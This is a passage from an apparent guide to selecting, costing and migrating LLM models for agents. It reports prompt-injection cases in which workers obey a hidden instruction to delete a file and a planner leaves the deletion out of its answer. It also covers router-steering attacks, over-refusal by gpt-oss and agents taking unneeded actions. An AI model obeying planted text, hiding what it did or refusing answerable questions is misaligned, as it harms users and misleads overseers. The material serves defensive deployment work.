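*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case with MiniMax M3 as the planner and smaller MiniMax models as workers. The user asked for a summary of Python advice from a page that contained a hidden instruction to delete a file. One worker deleted the file and returned the summary. A second worker, meant to check the first, read the same page and followed the same instruction. The planner accepted both results and didn't mention the missing file in its answer to the user. A single case doesn't establish how often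 this happens, but it shows why a second worker with the same model and tools is a weak check.

The attack can also spread to the planner. Dong and colleagues inserted malicious text at three points in their system and measured how often the agents carried out a harmful action.

| Where the attack entered | GPT-5 mini and nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| the request, as the planner received it | 82% | 89% |
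| the planner's instructions to the worker | 61% | 85% |
| the worker's result, on its way back to the planner | 76% | 78% |

The last row is the most relevant to hidden instructions in web pages. The researchers wrote directly into the messages, adapting the wording to each family of models, so the figures apply only once an attacker controls a worker's output. If an attacker gained that control in 5% of attempts and the planner then followed the attacker's instructions 76% of the time, the whole attack would succeed in about 4% of attempts.

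*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found lower rates in a system of six agents. Attacks sent from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that spread through the coordinating agent succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes another way attacks can spread, in which a new worker inherits the main agent's memory along with any malicious text in it.

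Dividing the work can make an agent safer if the worker that reads outside text has no tools. An attacker then has to get past both models, because hijacking the worker changes only its summary. The deployer can restrict the summary to fixed fields, such as an order number and a date, and treat their contents as untrusted. In *Kaer* (2026), the planner may revise its plan when a worker reports a failure, but the new plan has to pass the security policy before the system adopts it.

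### Attacks on the router

An attacker can also try to influence which model gets the task. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) found short strings of text that, when added to almost any question, made a router send it to the expensive model. The attack worked even without full knowledge of the router, because the strings could be developed on a different one. A customer could use it to get better answers than the company meant to pay for, or an attacker to run up the company's bill.

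*RerouteGuard* (2026) notes that an attacker could steer a request towards a weaker model to lower the quality of the answer, or towards a less secure one to avoid a stronger model's protections. Routers for agents may be more exposed to such attacks than routers for single questions. MTRouter, for example, reads the recent history of the task, including tool results, so text on a web page could affect which model it chooses.

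The deployer can limit the damage by basing the choice of model on facts an attacker can't change, such as the value of the order or the tools a step needs. It can also allow only resistant models to handle steps that combine untrusted text with powerful tools, whatever the router predicts.

### Falling back to another model

With fallback, the scaffold or provider calls the preferred model first. If the call fails or a safeguard blocks it, a second model receives the same context. This keeps the agent running, but the second model starts without a cache and may behave differently. The scaffold also needs to record completed actions so that, for example, if the refund agent's first model pays a customer just before its provider goes down, the second model doesn't pay the customer again.

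Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic repeated its simulated behaviour tests on the complete system, with about 1,000 sessions per model. The system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several alignment measures, including willingness to help with prohibited cyberattacks, because Opus 4.8 is less well aligned. Anthropic still judges the complete system to be safer. The tests mostly measure willingness to help, and Opus 4.8 is less capable, so its help would be less dangerous.

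That reasoning makes sense for a provider worried about people misusing its model, but it is less reassuring for a company whose own agent might be hijacked. Opus 4.8 is much easier to hijack than Opus 5 in coding work, and it needs no special cyber skills to leak an access key. An attacker might also cause the switch by planting text that sets off the classifier. The company should run its attack tests on the fallback model as well, or have the agent stop and call a person when the preferred model is unavailable.

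## Making the decision and revisiting it when models change

Once the tests are done, the deployer knows each candidate's success rate, cost, resistance to attack and behaviour when not under attack. One model is rarely best on all four, so the deployer needs a rule for combining the results.

### Two ways to combine the measurements

One way to choose a model is to set minimum standards, reject every candidate that misses one, and take the remaining model with the lowest cost per completed task. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose similar standards for deciding whether to accept a model update, and a high score in one category can't make up for a failure in another. In their example of a code-writing assistant, database code has to pass more than 95% of its tests, structured output has to be in the right format every time, and a security audit has to find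 no violations.

The other way is to put a price on every kind of failure and choose the model with the lowest sum:

expected monthly cost = running and repair + (attacks × success rate × average loss) + (tasks × overreach rate × average loss).

Minimum standards work badly for models close to the threshold. A model whose true success rate is exactly 95% will meet a 95% standard only about half the time, however many cases the test has. Several standards together can reject a good model by bad luck. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each of five unrelated standards has only a 77% chance of meeting all five. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. Standards also don't distinguish between models that meet them. Attack success rates of 0.9% and 0.1% both meet a 1% limit, but the lower rate may be worth more than the difference in price between the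 models.

The sum of expected costs works badly for rare and very large losses. Suppose an agent meets one attack a month and a successful attack would cost $50 million. The expected loss is $50 a month if one attack in a million succeeds, and $50,000 a month if one in a thousand does. A test in which 500 attacks all fail is compatible with both rates, and the deployer would need about 3 million failed attacks to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

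In an average, a small chance of bankruptcy also counts the same as a modest monthly bill. A company that could not survive the loss has good reason to pay more than the average to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. The sum leaves out harm to other people, such as customers whose data leaks, unless the deployer includes it.

It therefore makes sense to use standards for losses that the company could not survive or has no right to risk, and expected costs for everything else. Where possible, those standards should apply to the agent's permissions, because a company can check whether an agent can read an access key but not whether the probability of a loss is one in a million.

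### The expected loss from attacks

Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks a month, 10 of them contain an attack, and each successful attack costs $50,000. In the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. At Opus 5's rate, the expected loss is 10 × 0.002 × $50,000 = $1,000 a month, or 1 cent a task. At Sol's rate, it is $15,500, or 15.5 cents a task. The table gives the expected loss under other assumptions.

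| Attacks a month | Loss per success | Expected loss at 0.2% | Expected loss at 3.1% | Difference per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $15,500 | 14.5 cents |
| 10 | $500 | $10 | $155 | 0.15 cents |
| 1 | $50,000 | $100 | $1,550 | 1.5 cents |
| 100 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $155,000 | $1.45 |

If the more resistant model costs 5 cents more per task, the company pays an extra $5,000 a month. If each successful attack costs the company $50,000, the more resistant model is worth the extra money when the agent faces at least four attacks a month. If permissions cap the loss at $500, the agent would have to face about 345 attacks a month to justify the expense.

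The losses behind these averages arrive unevenly. With 10 attacks a month, the company should expect a successful one about every four years at 0.2% and about every three months at 3.1%. The chance of at least one within a year is 21% at the lower rate and 98% at the higher one. A company that uses the more resistant model will probably lose nothing in its first year and could wrongly conclude that nobody is attacking it.

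Benchmark rates are also poor estimates of how often attacks succeed in real use, and they can be too high or too low. The real rate could be far lower because benchmark designers choose attacks that have already worked on other models, while much of the hostile text on the web may be crude. But a skilled attacker who studies one company's agent could do much better than a fixed set of attacks. The rate also depends on the agent's tasks, because successful attacks tend to cluster in a few kinds of task. If the more resistant model's real rate were 2%, its advantage would shrink from 14.5 cents a task to 5.5 cents.

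The number of attacks is even harder to estimate than the success rate. A deployer can count the attempts its filters catch, but a successful attack may leave no obvious trace. The number can also depend on the choice of model, because attackers will return to an agent they have already beaten. The deployer should therefore calculate each model's cost under a wide range of assumptions. If the same model has the lowest cost throughout the range, the deployer doesn't need a precise estimate. Otherwise, it is usually easier to reduce the possible loss than to measure the attack rate more accurately.

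### Three worked decisions

The two rules lead to different choices for the three agents, mainly because the agents' permissions allow different losses. All prices and rates below are invented.

Attacks hardly matter for the document classifier. The company requires 99% of labels to be correct and estimates that each wrong label costs 5 cents in staff time.

| Model size | Correct labels | Running cost per 1,000 documents | Cost of wrong labels | Total |
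|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 98.5% | $0.20 | $0.75 | $0.95 |
| 9 billion | 99.2% | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| 26 billion | 99.6% | $1.20 | $0.20 | $1.40 |

Both rules select the 9-billion-parameter model. The smallest model misses the standard, and the largest costs more than its extra accuracy is worth. But which model has the lowest expected cost depends on how much an error costs. If a wrong label cost less than about 3 cents, the smallest model would have the lowest expected cost despite missing the standard, which would be a reason to check how the 1% limit was chosen. If the labels were used to control who may open a file and a wrong one cost more than 20 cents, the largest model would have the lowest expected cost.

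The retailer's refund agent handles 60,000 conversations a month. The cheaper model fails in 6% of them and the stronger one in 5%, and each failure costs £2 in staff time. About 600 customers a month try to get a refund they are not owed. They succeed 5% of the time with the cheaper model and 1% with the stronger one, and each successful attempt costs the retailer £80 on average.

| Monthly cost | Cheaper model | Stronger model |
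|---|---|---|
| Running the model | £600 | £3,000 |
| Handling failed conversations | £7,200 | £6,000 |
| Refunds lost to dishonest customers | £2,400 | £480 |
| Total | £10,200 | £9,480 |

If the retailer's standard is at most one wrongly paid refund per 1,000 conversations, both models meet it, the cheaper one with 30 such refunds a month and the stronger one with 6. Under the standards rule, the retailer would choose the cheaper model, which costs £7,800 to run and repair, against £9,000 for the stronger one. However, the stronger model costs less in total once the lost refunds are included. The expected-cost rule is better here because each loss is at most £200 and there are enough of them to count.

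The result is close, however, and the cheaper model would be the better choice if there were fewer than 375 dishonest attempts a month. The calculation also depends on a one-point difference in failures, and the retailer would need between 800 and 8,000 test cases to detect a difference that small. The retailer could reasonably start with either model and revise the figures after a month of checking refunds.

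The coding agent does 600 tasks a month, and 6 of them contain an attack. The more capable candidate fails on 15% of tasks, and attacks against it succeed 3.1% of the time. The more attack-resistant candidate fails on 18% of tasks, and attacks against it succeed 0.2% of the time. Each failure costs $30 in developer time.

| Monthly cost | More capable model | More resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $900 | $1,200 |
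| Repairing failures | $2,700 | $3,240 |
| Attacks, if a leaked key costs $1 million | $186,000 | $12,000 |
| Attacks, if permissions keep the average loss to $500 | $93 | $6 |
| Total with keys in reach | $189,600 | $16,440 |
| Total with keys out of reach | $3,693 | $4,446 |

If the agent can read the keys, the more resistant model is far cheaper, but it still leaves a 13% chance of a million-dollar leak within a year. Few companies would accept that risk to save their developers some time. A standard of "no leaked secrets" would not help the company choose a model, because no test can show that a model's leak rate is zero. The company can meet that standard by putting the keys where the agent cannot read them.

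After that change, the more capable model looks about $750 a month cheaper. But a hijacked agent can still add a harmful line to a bug fix. If one successful attack in 100 got past the reviewer this way and cost $1 million, the average loss per successful attack would rise from $500 to $10,500, and the more resistant model would be cheaper by about $1,000 a month. The company can't reliably measure how often its reviewers would miss such a line. The more resistant model costs only $840 a month more to run and repair, so it is the more prudent choice unless another safeguard limits the damage.

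### How long a choice lasts

A deployer can usually ask for a fixed version of a model by using an identifier that includes a date. This prevents the provider from moving the agent to a newer model without warning, but the provider can still change the servers and safeguards. Chishti and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on faults in 2025 that misrouted up to 16% of requests for one model, with no change in the model's name.

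A fixed version also stops working when the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models in its programming interface (API) but may give as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public releases. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for changes that moved an application off a retired model. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the model was shut down.

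Kim's abstract overstates the result by describing these applications as already failing. Two people classified a sample of the late changes and found that 40% repaired a broken application, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no fault, and 14% only tidied up old references. That suggests about a third of all the migrations repaired something broken. The study also covers only public code, and companies with paying customers may be more careful.

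Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, only about 13% of migrations were late, compared with 79–98% for Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice. But 97% were late for one OpenAI preview model with 183 days' notice, so long notice is not enough if nobody is tracking the date. In 8% of genuine migrations, the application had hidden the failure. For example, one program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A refund agent whose scaffold turns every error into a polite apology could also fail for weeks without anyone noticing.

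Agents take more work to migrate to a new model than simpler applications do. The median migration added 63 lines of code for applications with tools or agents and 6 for those that only sent prompts. Applications that already used a software layer supporting several providers migrated late about as often as the rest (70% versus 72%).

The schedule can be much shorter for an agent that runs inside a provider's own product. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026), OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026 that GPT-5.5, then less than six months old, would leave ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October, and told Codex users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that OpenAI then set GPT-5.6's retirement for 23 December. A team that switched to Sol on 14 October therefore had ten weeks before it had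 to switch again. OpenAI says it will generally keep retiring models that are two generations old.

The API runs on a different timetable. At the start of December, GPT-5.5 still had no shutdown date there, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). For the older models in the title, OpenAI gave six months' notice and planned no automatic rerouting, so requests that still use the old names will fail. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini raises the price per million tokens from $0.25 to $1 for input and from $2 to $5 for output. The new models also lack the "minimal" reasoning effort setting that GPT-5 accepted. A forced replacement can therefore change the cost calculation as well as the agent's behaviour.

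### What breaks when the model changes

A new model can have a higher average score and still fail on cases that the old one handled. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 test questions to three OpenAI models, 50 times each, changing only which model they called. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.3%.

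GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the same test. Nearly all of the gap disappeared when the scoring ignored small formatting differences. A person reading Sol's answers might not notice a decline, but a scaffold that accepts only one exact format would reject more of them.

Those tests used single questions, whereas Toloka, a company that runs its own agent leaderboard, compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that every GPT-5.6 configuration scored lower than its GPT-5.5 counterpart, although Sol and Terra did better on most public agent tests. In workflows that went from reliable success to reliable failure, two-thirds of the failures were unnecessary actions or wrong values written to a record. The newer models usually found the right information, then created duplicate records or tried a change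 again. A refund agent that did this might pay a customer twice. The workflows are private, so outsiders can't check how typical they are.

The effect of a new model also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether search results are relevant. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.8% of judgements got worse with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Deployers can't easily predict which cases will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, predicted this across different tasks and updates.

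Replacing a model can change how often the agent answers. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent framework for research groups, reports that the model gpt-oss declined to answer a third of the questions for which a source was available, even after reading the source. About 90% of the answers it did give were correct. A single accuracy figure would mix refusals with wrong answers, so the framework's developers recommend tracking them separately. They also found that a model from a new family may need different router settings.

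#### Memory written by the old model

An agent's stored memory can become less useful when a different model reads it. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small open-weight models, one Llama and one Qwen, write notes on 48 invented histories and then answer questions from each other's notes. When the models switched from their own notes to each other's, one model's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points and the other's fell by 13.3. This is likely because Qwen wrote better notes. In a preliminary check, its notes kept 86% of the evidence needed for the answers, while Llama's kept 65%.

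Facts stored in a fixed format survived the change almost perfectly. Rewriting the old notes without the original history never brought the new model to 90% of its normal performance. Rewriting them with the original history did so in 34 of 48 cases for one direction of the change. These results come from two small models, so they don't establish how large the effect would be for today's flagships, but they are a good reason to keep the original records as well as the agent's summaries, where privacy rules allow.

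### Testing and releasing a replacement

The deployer can reuse the private test that helped choose the first model as a regression test, a fixed set of cases run again after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including essential tasks and past failures, and running the set whenever the model, the prompts, the search system or the main documents change. For an agent, the deployer should also run it when tools, permissions, effort settings or provider safeguards change. A small daily run can catch changes that the provider doesn't announce.

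If the old model passed 170 of 200 test cases and the new one passes 174, the new model might have fixed 12 failures and introduced 8. If the 8 new failures are clumsy answers, the change is probably acceptable, but if they include wrong refunds, it isn't. The tests of hidden instructions and overreach also need repeating, since a newer model isn't always safer.

Some failures need only a new prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio runs its tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats this until they pass. It then runs a separate regression test to check that the new prompts haven't broken anything else. The company's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut that to a couple of weeks. If people have to judge the answers, checking every one may be too slow. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts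 and colleagues (2026) describe a statistical method that uses a limited number of human judgements to correct automatic scores. They used it to choose replacement models for a question-answering system with 5.3 million interactions a month.

The next step is a trial on shadow traffic, in which the new model receives copies of real requests while the old model continues to serve users. The new model's tools must be simulated or read-only, or it could pay every refund a second time. The trial works well for a document classifier, whose tasks are independent. It is less informative for a conversation, because the customer is responding to the old model. If the new model would have asked a different question, the rest of the copied conversation doesn't show how the customer would have answered it. The retailer can still give both models the same history at each point in the conversation and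 compare their next actions.

In a staged release, the new model then serves a small share of real users, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. If the retailer starts with 5% of its 2,000 daily conversations, the new model handles 100 a day. That will quickly expose a broken tool or a sharp rise in complaints, but it won't reveal a small change in fraud, because an agent that wrongly pays one refund in every 2,000 conversations would do so about once every 20 days.

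Rollback means returning to the old model if the new one does badly. The deployer has to keep the old prompts, settings and memory as well as the model's name, because the new prompts may not suit the old model. Rollback can't recover money the agent has already paid out. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that rolling back after a successful upgrade can worsen more judgements than the upgrade did. Rollback becomes impossible once the provider shuts the old model down, so a team should finish its staged release well before that date.

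Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends reconsidering models continuously because their prices and abilities change so fast. Anthropic, for example, priced Opus 5.5 20% below Opus 5, which was only two months older. But if testing and moving an agent costs $10,000 and the new model saves $1,000 a month, the company needs ten months to recover the money. Kim cites estimates that models now last only 6 to 12 months before retirement, so the company might be forced to switch again before then. It is often better to skip small improvements and wait to switch until the current model's scheduled retirement.

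### Losing access without a retirement date

A deployer can also lose a model for reasons unrelated to its age. In June 2026, a US government order took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release, according to *Fable 5 Shutdown, SpaceX Buys Cursor, OpenAI Recruits McKinsey* in the newsletter The Creators AI. Other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The loss was temporary, since later versions of Fable are on general sale, but an agent that could run only on Fable 5 would have stopped without warning.

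Business disputes can also threaten access. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a coding tool that offers its users OpenAI's models. On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that access would end on 12 November, because OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI said the 76 days' notice was the longest its contract provided. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider ends the service.

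The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, now called Grok Build, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The agreement covers the GPT-6 family and adds unspecified protections on how SpaceX may use the models. A team that rushed to leave in September would have paid for an unnecessary move, but a team with no alternative would have depended for three months on a negotiation between two other companies.

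A tested second model avoids both problems. The deployer can run the regression and attack tests on it whenever either model changes, keep its prompts up to date, and switch only if access ends. During the Fable suspension, another Claude model could have replaced it, but Cursor's users needed a model from a different provider.
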